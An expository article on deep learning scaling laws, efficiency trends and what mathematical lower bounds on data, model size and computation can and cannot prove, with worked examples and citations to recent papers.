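# Mathematical guarantees and empirical trends in the cost and quality of deep learning

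## Scaling, efficiency and the difference between a proof and a trend

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers train large artificial neural networks on data instead of programming their behaviour. A network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training changes these numbers in small steps until the outputs improve. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are the best-known product. In recent years, networks have improved fairly smoothly as developers have used more computation and data to train them. The computation needed for any fixed level of ability has also dropped quickly as researchers have found better methods and better data.

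Both regularities began as measurements, though people arguing about the future of AI often treat them as laws of nature. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a task needs at least a certain amount of data or computation, or that some method needs no more than a certain amount. Such a result holds wherever its assumptions hold, but even a trend that forms a straight line on a graph has no such guarantee.

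### Loss and training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to make this prediction from a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

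No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly random. Many words besides "chocolate" can follow "I really like", and the phrase doesn't determine which one will. The part of the loss that comes from this randomness is called the irreducible loss. Better training can lower only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A program can store a token of probability p in about log2(1/p) bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model by rewarding it, for instance for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities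 for pacing the frontier*.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For standard designs it comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates the corrections, takes about four more, for a total of about six. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses this rule with a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens and takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The rule leaves out the operations of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, but these are typically a small fraction of the total.

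### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. The simplest version uses compute alone:

L = E + A / C^a

Here L is the loss, E the irreducible loss and C the training compute. The coefficient A sets the level of the reducible loss, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes how researchers obtain such a curve. They train models while varying the model size, number of tokens and other settings, keep the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fit E, A and a to those runs. The curve therefore describes the best recipes the researchers tried, and significantly better ones may exist.

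If a = 0.15, halving the reducible loss requires C^0.15 to double, so compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.15), or about 100. Halving it again takes another factor of 100. If the irreducible loss were 1.7 and a model's loss were 1.9, 100 times the compute would lower the model's loss to 1.8, and 10,000 times would lower it to 1.75.

The value 0.15 is illustrative, but it is based on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which fitted an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens (*Predict before you train*, 2026). If a developer splits compute between the two in the best proportion, the combined exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 across vision, language and audio. In the formula above, an exponent of 0.07 would mean about 20,000 times the compute for one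 halving, and 0.35 would mean about seven times.

Some of this spread comes from how researchers treat E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits six models from the Pythia family with and without an irreducible-loss term, and the exponent for model size changes by nearly a factor of two. In the halving calculation, cutting the exponent in half squares the answer, so 100 becomes 10,000. The data do not always determine E, and in the particle-physics models of *Predict before you train*, any irreducible loss from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well.

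### Efficiency gains

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method or dataset cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If the old method needed compute C and the gain is G, the new one needs C/G. The research institute Epoch AI pictures this as shifting the whole curve of performance against training compute to the left. A developer who still uses C therefore gets the performance that used to require G × C.

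If efficiency triples every year, a loss that takes a hundred times the compute today can be reached with no extra compute in log(100)/log(3) years, or about 4.2. The tripling rate is illustrative, like the first number, but it is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The 90% interval for that halving time is 2 to 22 months, which would change the 4.2 years to between about one and twelve years.

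If an improvement helps equally at every scale, it changes only the coefficient, not the exponent. With a = 0.15, a threefold efficiency gain lowers A by about 15%. In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that most improvements are of this kind, because generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, while data and architecture affect the coefficients. Epoch AI cautions that assuming an equal gain at every scale is a simplification. Some changes seem to steepen the curve, so their efficiency gain grows with training compute. For these scale-dependent improvements, a figure such as "3 times" is meaningful only for a stated amount of compute.

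### Four claims and what would prove each

Someone who holds that scaling will continue may have any of four claims in mind. They need different proofs.

| Claim | What would prove it |
|---|---|
| More compute will keep lowering loss. | An upper bound: some method gets as close as one likes to the irreducible loss, given enough compute. |
| Large compute and data will stay necessary. | A lower bound: no method in a stated class can manage with less than some large amount. |
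| The cost of a fixed ability will keep falling. | A series of upper bounds: methods exist that reach the same ability with less and less compute. |
| Lower loss will keep bringing useful abilities. | A theorem linking loss to ability. Nobody has one. |

Sorting a list is a simpler task for which both kinds of bound exist. Merge sort, which works by comparing pairs of items, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. This is an upper bound, and proving it requires analyzing only that one method. The lower bound is 8,530, because no method that works by comparing pairs can guarantee success with fewer comparisons. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k arrangements, and 1,000 items have too many possible arrangements for any k below 8,530. This argument covers every program that sorts by comparing pairs, including those nobody has written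 yet, but not programs that sort in other ways. For example, if the items are whole numbers between 1 and 10, a program can count how often each number occurs without comparing any two items.

Showing that deep learning will continue to need large amounts of compute and data requires a proven lower bound that covers every training method in some class, including methods nobody has invented. The narrower the class, the more room developers have to find a method outside it. Expensive training runs can't replace such a proof, because they show only what developers spent, which may be more than was needed.

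It is easier to show that more compute will keep lowering loss. The best achievable loss almost trivially never rises with compute, since a developer with a larger budget can always repeat the smaller run and stop there. Whether it keeps falling, and how fast, is an open question. Any fall has to end at the irreducible loss, and nobody knows its value for real text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown value among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes in using loss as a yardstick.

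The compute needed for a fixed ability has been falling, and each training run that reaches an old result with less compute demonstrates that less is enough. No such demonstration exists for next year's savings. The fall also cannot continue forever. If the compute needed kept falling by a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10^24 operations would shrink to a single operation in about 50 years. Every ability therefore has some minimum compute requirement, even if no one ever proves a useful figure for it.

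### From loss to ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two hypotheses that are both often called "scaling". The weak version says that loss falls as a power law of compute. An experiment could refute this by showing that loss flattens out as compute grows. The strong version says that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute this version as it stands, because its proponents do not commit in advance to which abilities will appear, or when. They also think the weak version would interest few people if it had no connection with the strong one, which seems right, since companies don't build data centres just to lower loss.

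Abilities are hard to predict from loss partly because a steady improvement in prediction can look like an ability that arrives late and suddenly. Suppose a model solves a question only if it gets ten tokens in a row right, each with the same independent probability. At a probability of 0.5 per token (a loss of 0.69), it solves about one question in a thousand. At 0.8 (a loss of 0.22) it solves 11%, and at 0.95 (a loss of 0.05) it solves 60%. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, make the general point that nonlinear scoring can make abilities appear emergent. In this example, the score can be calculated from the loss only because the task is fixed and every token has the same chance of being right. Real loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one rare skill may barely affect it.

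Recent Anthropic figures, reported by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, show that models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in capability. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

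That does not refute the claim that lower loss leads to greater ability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, and of those two, the one with the lower loss scored higher. But the figures do show that a finished model's ability can't be inferred from its pretraining loss. High loss doesn't prove that a model is incapable either. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that occur. A theorem linking loss to ability would need assumptions that exclude such cases and address the later stages of training.

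### What a fitted curve can establish

Each point on a scaling curve is a training run that reached a certain loss with a certain amount of compute. The run shows that this much compute is enough, but not whether half as much would also have been enough. A scaling curve is therefore a smooth line through a set of upper bounds on the compute needed, and it is a mistake to read it as a minimum. Each efficiency gain shows that the same loss can be reached with less compute than an earlier curve indicated.

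The fitted line is a conjecture beyond the last data point. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of more than 50 studies, conclude that scaling laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. Trends over time are even less reliable. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them by date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the first line would have predicted losses that were much too high. The change does not contradict the formula L = E + A/C^a, because the chart plots loss against date, not compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training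 FLOP. The bend may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

Proofs also have a weakness, because they concern idealised models of learning, whereas fitted curves concern the systems that people build. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, labels theorems, proof sketches and empirical laws separately and observes that a bound can be valid but numerically loose. For instance, a theorem that a network needs at least a thousand examples is true but useless if the network needs a trillion in practice.

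### The frontier and the fixed ability

Large compute can stay necessary while costs keep falling, depending on what the compute is for. Suppose some ability takes 10^24 operations today, and the leading developers use 10^26 on their best models. If efficiency triples every year, then after four years it has risen 81-fold, and the same ability takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which a far smaller organisation can afford. A leading developer who still uses 10^26 operations gets what would have taken 8.1 × 10^27 under the old methods, so matching the best model of the day still takes 10^26, even though matching the best model of four years ago takes far less compute. The release in January 2025 of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone could download, set off a long argument in which the two sides often meant different things by "necessary".

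Scaling and efficiency conflict only if one assumes that a fixed ability will always take large amounts of compute. A lower bound could prove this for a particular ability, and would also set a level below which the compute it needs could not fall. At the frontier, a lower bound could show that the minimum compute rises as the target loss falls, but not that developers will keep paying for lower loss. That depends on what the resulting models are worth and what rivals spend.

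## What theorems prove about the least data, model size and computation needed

It is much easier to prove how much data or storage a learner needs than how much computation it needs. A proof that a learner needs a certain number of examples only has to show that fewer examples don't determine the answer, since no amount of computing power can make up for missing information. A proof about computation has to rule out every program that uses less computation. The firmest results therefore concern information, and how far they constrain real language models depends on what they assume about text.

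### The entropy floor

One lower bound holds for every language model, though it limits the loss and not the cost. Suppose the next token is "a" with probability 0.5, "b" with 0.25 and "c" with 0.25. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 1.04. A model that gives each token a third has a loss of 1.10. No assignment gets below 1.04, which is the entropy of the three probabilities. In general,

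expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones,

and the divergence is never negative. The entropy is the irreducible loss.

The proof assumes nothing about the model or its training, except that the text is new to the model, because a memorised passage can have a loss near zero. The floor also depends on context, since the last page of a detective novel is more predictable to someone who has read the rest of the book than to someone who has read only the paragraph before it.

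Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, split expected loss into four parts. One is the entropy, the lowest loss any model can reach. The others come from a model too small to represent the truth, too few examples, and predictions that make poor use of what the parameters contain. Jeon and Van Roy have no theory for that last part, so they set it to zero by assuming perfect inference. They count compute as parameters times examples. They prove only an upper bound on the remaining loss, so their result does not establish a minimum amount of compute, and the bound applies to artificial data generated by a network with one hidden layer.

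### Universal approximation and no free lunch

In 1989, Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. This universal approximation theorem gives no useful estimate of how many units are enough. One generic way to build an approximation is to divide the input space into tiles, but with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and tiles of side 0.1, this takes 10 billion tiles. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise well, since a large enough lookup table can approximate the same functions and isn't expected to generalise well. Nor does it establish how many examples training needs or whether training finds the right parameters.

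The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published in 1996, shows that no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when results are averaged over all possible rules. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each string of 10 bits. There are 1,024 strings, so a learner that has seen the answers for 1,000 of them must still predict the other 24. About 17 million ways of filling in those 24 answers fit the examples, and exactly half of them give "yes" for any particular unseen string. Averaged over these possibilities, every method is right half the time on the unseen strings, the same as it would be without the examples.

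The proof is sound, but it assumes that every rule is equally likely, and almost all of those rules have no pattern. Text has many patterns, which is why models can predict unseen text better than chance. The theorem shows that learning requires some assumption about the data, so any informative lower bound must specify which rules are possible.

### Smooth functions in many dimensions

Statisticians often assume that the unknown function is smooth. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered a learner that sees n noisy values of a function of d variables. The smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded, so s = 1 means the function has no infinitely steep slopes. Stone proved that for the worst function in this class, no estimator's squared error falls faster than

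n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

The reason is easiest to see for s = 1. Suppose the input space is divided into small cubes of side h, and the function has either a bump or a dip of height about h in each cube. If the n examples are spread evenly, each cube contains about n × h^d of them, and averaging those leaves an error of about 1/√(n × h^d) from the noise. If h is smaller than this error, nobody can tell the bumps from the dips. The largest h for which this happens is about n^(-1/(2+d)), and the squared error is about h², which gives Stone's rate.

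For a function of d variables with smoothness s, halving the squared error takes 2^(1 + d/(2s)) times as much data. With s = 1, that is 2.8 times as much for one variable, 64 times for ten and about 2 × 10^15 times for a hundred. This growth with the number of variables is called the curse of dimensionality. It is weaker for smoother functions, and with s = 10, ten variables require only 2.8 times as much data.

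Stone's theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it is about the worst function in the class. A language model's input consists of thousands of tokens, so if predicting the next token were as hard as learning the worst function with s = 1, no feasible dataset would be large enough. Models do learn from feasible datasets, so text must have more structure than the condition s = 1 requires.

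The data may fill only a small part of the space. Photographs of a statue on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, they all lie along a single curve. For suitable methods, the amount of data needed then depends on this intrinsic dimension, which is one here, rather than on the number of pixels. Some derivations of the power law start from this assumption.

The function may also be a composition of simple parts, a case Schmidt-Hieber (2020) analysed in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*. Suppose a function of 16 variables combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so every step has only two inputs. With s = 1 at every step, a deep network can reach a squared error of about n^(-1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes 4 times the data, compared with 512 times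 for an arbitrary function of 16 variables. The pairing does not have to be built into the network. However, the theorem assumes that training comes close to the best fit among networks with few non-zero parameters, which ordinary gradient training may not do.

Schmidt-Hieber shows that even with this structure, the worst-case rate cannot be much better than n^(-1/2). Such rates help explain why learning is possible at all, but they don't give the minimum data a language model needs to reach a given loss. Calculating that would require knowing the smoothness and structure of next-token prediction, which are unknown.

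### Room for facts

Facts that a model cannot derive from a rule take up space in its memory. If a billion people each have a random nine-digit telephone number, their numbers contain about 30 billion bits. A model with 16-bit parameters therefore needs at least about 1.9 billion parameters to store them all, however it is trained, because a smaller model has fewer possible states than there are possible telephone directories. The training data must also contain every number, since the chance of guessing an unseen one is one in a billion.

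Real networks store less than this limit allows. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports that models trained on invented biographies stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit with 100 repetitions. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8. The telephone directory needs 15 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, and 8.3 billion at 3.6. Both figures are measurements of current designs and training methods, and the proven limit is still 16 bits per parameter.

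This bound applies to real models, with two qualifications. Facts that follow from others need little room; for example, a short program can replace a large multiplication table. A model can also look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters, in which case the bits must still be stored, but a disk can hold them without any training. A small model may therefore reason well without having room for trivia, and counting arguments give no reason to think that reasoning needs a large model.

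### Rules that are hard to find

Sometimes the data are enough to determine the answer, but finding it takes too much computation. For example, a few messages and their encrypted versions are usually enough to determine a cipher's 128-bit key, but trying every key takes about 3.4 × 10^38 attempts. A program that learned to predict the cipher's output from examples would have broken the cipher, so no efficient program can learn a secure cipher. Klivans and Sherstov used this kind of argument in 2006 to show that learning intersections of half-spaces, which a small two-layer network can represent, is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. These proofs cover every efficient learning method, but each depends on a conjecture about cryptography.

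Statistical-query bounds need no such conjecture, because they restrict the learner. A statistical-query learner, which Kearns introduced, can use only averages over the data, each with some small error. Suppose the unknown rule is a parity, which outputs whether the number of ones among a fixed subset of 100 input bits is odd. There are 2^100 such rules, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. An average accurate to one part in a million can single out at most about 10^12 of them, so the learner needs around 10^18 averages. A program that can read individual examples can treat each one as an equation and find the rule from about 110 examples with roughly a million operations.

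Gradient training comes close to this restriction because a gradient is an average over a batch of examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) proves that networks of practical size fail to learn parities when training is noisy enough or keeps little memory of each example. It also shows that gradient descent can learn them if it uses exact gradients, takes one example at a time and starts from a carefully chosen point. The limit therefore applies to certain ways of training, and programs that process the examples differently can learn parities easily.

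Raz proved unconditionally in 2016 that any program that learns a parity of k bits needs either memory that grows as k² or a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers by an unreleased OpenAI model, also lists memory–sample bounds for regression without noise.

These results don't imply that language is hard to learn. Parity is hard for gradient methods because a learner that knows 99 of the 100 relevant bits still predicts no better than chance, so training has no slope to follow. In language, partial knowledge improves predictions, since a model that knows only how common each word is already beats a uniform guess, and learning grammar helps further. Researchers have struggled to turn this difference into a theorem. *Distribution-specific hardness of learning neural networks* (Shamir, 2018) gave evidence that neither well-behaved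 inputs nor a well-behaved target function is enough on its own to make networks learnable by gradient methods.

Text probably contains some hard passages. Suppose a web page prints the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes and then the smaller prime. The product determines the smaller prime, so the smaller prime has zero entropy given the product. A model that cannot factor the product would have a total loss of about 2,300 nats on the smaller prime's digits. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, the lowest loss that any practical model can reach is higher than the entropy of the text. The gap over all text may be tiny, since such passages are rare.

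### Answering at once and reasoning in steps

Some theorems concern the transformer, the design used by nearly all large language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from different token positions, and it does this for all positions in parallel. A longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

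*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists proofs about this limit. Strobl showed in 2023 that a transformer recognises only languages in the class TC0 if its attention averages equally over the best-matching positions and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

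Finding the final order of five cards after a long series of swaps is a problem that probably lies outside TC0. Each swap depends on the result of the ones before it, and nobody knows a way to do them all in a fixed number of parallel steps. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to do one easy step at a time. Transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time if they can write intermediate text whose length is polynomial in the input's length.

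A lemma in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that reasoning chains of logarithmic length stay within TC0, because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. With an alphabet of two symbols and an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of 10 symbols has only 1,024 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be 10^50 possible chains. The number of chains still grows polynomially with input length, but no real circuit could check that many. Ten tokens of reasoning could therefore make a large difference to a real model despite the lemma.

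*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) bounds the accuracy of any transformer that cannot use the content of its chain, however it is trained. A transformer can exceed these bounds only if the tokens of its chain build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. The experiments used problems like the card problem. Small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every input length with a chain and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Erasing the chain also returned open-weight reasoning models to the baseline, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

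*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens needed for a range of algorithmic problems, and these bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors. The proofs assume that attention picks out single positions, whereas real models take a weighted average over all of them. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) assumes a limit on how much information can flow from one part of the input to the next, and proves that three problems then need a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the input length. One is deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. For an input ten times as long, the model needs at least ten times as many tokens, and the computation grows about a hundredfold because each token attends to all the earlier ones. In experiments, frontier models used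 more tokens than the bound requires, and their accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers gave them too few.

The majority problem also shows how much these results depend on their idealised assumptions. A TC0 circuit solves it with a single gate, and a transformer that can average precisely over all positions needs no reasoning tokens for it. The linear bound applies only if information flow inside the model is as narrow as the proof assumes. It also doesn't apply to a model that can run code, because a one-line program can count the ones.

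These bounds apply to the computation needed to produce an answer, not to pretraining. They indirectly increase the computation needed for training, because reinforcement learning on hard problems also has to generate the long chains of thought.

### The fourth-power argument

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to derive a minimum price for progress from statistical theory. They reasoned from three premises:

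- Networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data.
- Training costs the number of parameters times the number of examples, so compute grows at least as the square of the data.
- The root mean squared error falls at most as 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times the examples.

Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 times the data and 16 times the compute. If performance is defined as the inverse of the error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance. Thompson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

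A simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible variables matter illustrates how more flexible models need more data and computation. A model given only those 10 variables reaches a certain accuracy with 15 observations. A model given all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations to reach the same accuracy, or 175 if it uses a technique that favors simple solutions. The technique reduces the data needed much more than the computation, because the model still has to process all 1,000 variables.

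The premise about parameters does not fit language models, which are commonly trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Computation still grows with the square of the data if developers increase parameters and data in proportion, which was the best allocation in the Chinchilla study and, for large compute budgets, in Jeon and Van Roy's analysis. But developers can instead train a model of fixed size on more data, or use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters.

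The 1/√n rate is also limited to noisy data. Without noise, ten independent examples determine the ten coefficients of a linear formula exactly. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, found that the errors of networks on noiseless data were very far from the lower limit. This exception matters less for language, because text is noisy. But in language modeling, a small error in the estimated probabilities typically raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of that error. The required compute then grows with the second power of the improvement in loss instead of the fourth, so halving the reducible loss takes 4 times the compute. The Chinchilla exponents imply about 100 times. If Thompson's argument gives a lower limit for language models, current methods are far from it.

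Thompson and colleagues found a similar gap in data from 1,058 research papers. On ImageNet, a test of image classification, compute had grown as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. At that rate, halving the error rate takes 512 times the compute. The power was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, translation and named-entity recognition. They concluded that progress along current lines would soon become unaffordable and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods.

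The projections for object detection have since failed. The best system in the 2020 data had an error of 46.7% on the COCO benchmark, and Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 30% would take a billion times as much compute. In 2023 Zong, Song and Liu's Co-DETR reached 34%. On the 2020 curve, that would have taken about three million times the compute of the 2020 system, or around 3 × 10^29 operations, far more than any known training run has used. Most of the improvement came from better designs and pretraining on other images. Progress was slower on ImageNet, where CoCa, a Google model from 2022, lowered the error from 11.5% to 9.0%.

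These results do not contradict what Thompson and colleagues wrote about progress along current lines, since they expected researchers to look for better methods. The steep curves failed, having mixed good and bad training methods from many papers and measured the computation people had used rather than the minimum needed. The fourth-power lower bound has not failed, but it assumes one style of training, and a method outside that style could need less computation.

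### Why strong lower bounds on computation are rare

Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all yes-or-no functions of 100 bits need circuits with about 10^28 gates, because there are far fewer smaller circuits than functions. Proving that one particular useful function needs a large circuit is much more difficult, because any regularity in the function might make a smaller circuit possible.

One obstacle to proving how much computation learning needs is the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can, a program could quickly find the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples, and with enough examples such a circuit provably generalises. A proof that no efficient method can learn the functions that small circuits compute would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

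The lower bounds proved for general computation are still far below that level. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains that a program running for T steps becomes a circuit of roughly T log T gates, so a lower bound on circuit size also gives one on running time. Until November 2026, nobody had proved that any function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two mathematicians then noticed such a bound in a paper by an OpenAI model. The bound for deciding whether all n items in a list are different grows as n times a power of log n. OpenAI's proof covers networks of small tensors, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplied a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits.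 For a million items, log n is about 20, so even a full factor of log n would raise the minimum only twentyfold.

Strong lower bounds exist for weaker machines. A circuit with two layers of AND and OR gates needs more than 500,000 gates to compute the parity of 20 bits, while a chain of 19 gates is enough if each gate can compute the parity of two bits. Chukhin proves that for circuits of any fixed depth, exhaustive search is close to optimal for finding orthogonal vectors, a standard problem about pairs of bit strings. These bounds do not cover transformers, because the circuits they apply to have no majority gates.

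Algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, are another restricted class. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, that such circuits cannot efficiently compute a function called the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that this result doesn't carry over to ordinary computers because they can also manipulate individual bits and may be much more powerful. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that OpenAI's lower bound on matrix multiplication has the same limitation.

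Razborov and Rudich explained in the 1990s why many attempts to prove strong circuit lower bounds fail. A large family of arguments, which they called natural proofs, could succeed only by breaking ciphers that cryptographers think are secure. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, expects that the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid this barrier because they end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs a function that differs from everything on a list.

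Where theorists lack unconditional proofs, they derive lower bounds from conjectures, and some widely used conjectures have turned out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with n variables, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's exponent as a constant times n log log n/√(log n). At n = 1,000 the factor log log n/√(log n) is still about 1, so the formula implies no practical saving, but hundreds of lower bounds relied on the hypothesis and are no longer established by their proofs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and Frei, 2026) recovers weaker versions of the typical bounds from an older hypothesis that remains plausible.

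Attention was one of the affected problems. Theorists had used a stronger form of the refuted hypothesis to show that, in some settings, no algorithm can compute attention over n tokens in much less than n² steps (10^12 for a million tokens). According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), the proofs still hold because they need only the conjecture that finding orthogonal vectors is hard. That conjecture is still open. The bound is also limited to the worst inputs to attention and doesn't apply to other designs that could replace it.

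Experts disagree about how soon stronger results will come. Fortnow wrote on 24 November 2026 that settling P versus NP remained far out of reach. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Even that proof would not establish the minimum computation needed to train a language model. It would show that some problems have hard instances, but a language model needs only to predict the text that people actually write, which may not include those instances.

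## Why loss falls as a power law, and what the derivations assume

Researchers derive scaling laws by assuming something about typical text, or about how networks train, and calculating how fast the loss should fall, whereas Stone's theorem starts from the worst case. They disagree about where the exponent comes from. Most attribute it to patterns in the data, in which case it could be different for different text. Since 2025, a group around Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT has attributed it to the design of the transformer, in which case it should be the same for nearly any text.

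### Dimensions and rare facts

In 2020 Sharma and Kaplan proposed that a network divides the space its data occupy into regions and fits a simple function in each one. If the data fill d dimensions, a network with N parameters can make about N regions, each with sides of about N^(-1/d). When a linear function is fitted to a smooth curve, the error is about the square of that length. The loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as N^(-4/d). Bahri and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to the spacing between training examples.

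Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula on artificial tasks generated by random networks, but its premise is doubtful for language. For the formula to give the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.34, text would have to occupy a continuous space of about 12 dimensions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out that a sequence of discrete tokens does not obviously occupy any continuous space.

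Hutter in 2021 and Michaud and colleagues in 2023 derived power laws from how often different facts or skills are needed. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate facts or skills, and that the k-th most common one comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(-z), with z above 1. A learner that has read D tokens has probably met every fact with a frequency above 1/D, or roughly the D^(1/z) most common ones. The others still cause errors, and their combined frequency falls as D^(-(z-1)/z). If z is 1.25, 32 times the data covers 16 times as many facts and halves the errors. A model with room for only N facts makes the fewest errors by storing the most common ones. Its errors then fall as N^(-(z-1)), so with the same z, a model 16 times the size makes half as many.

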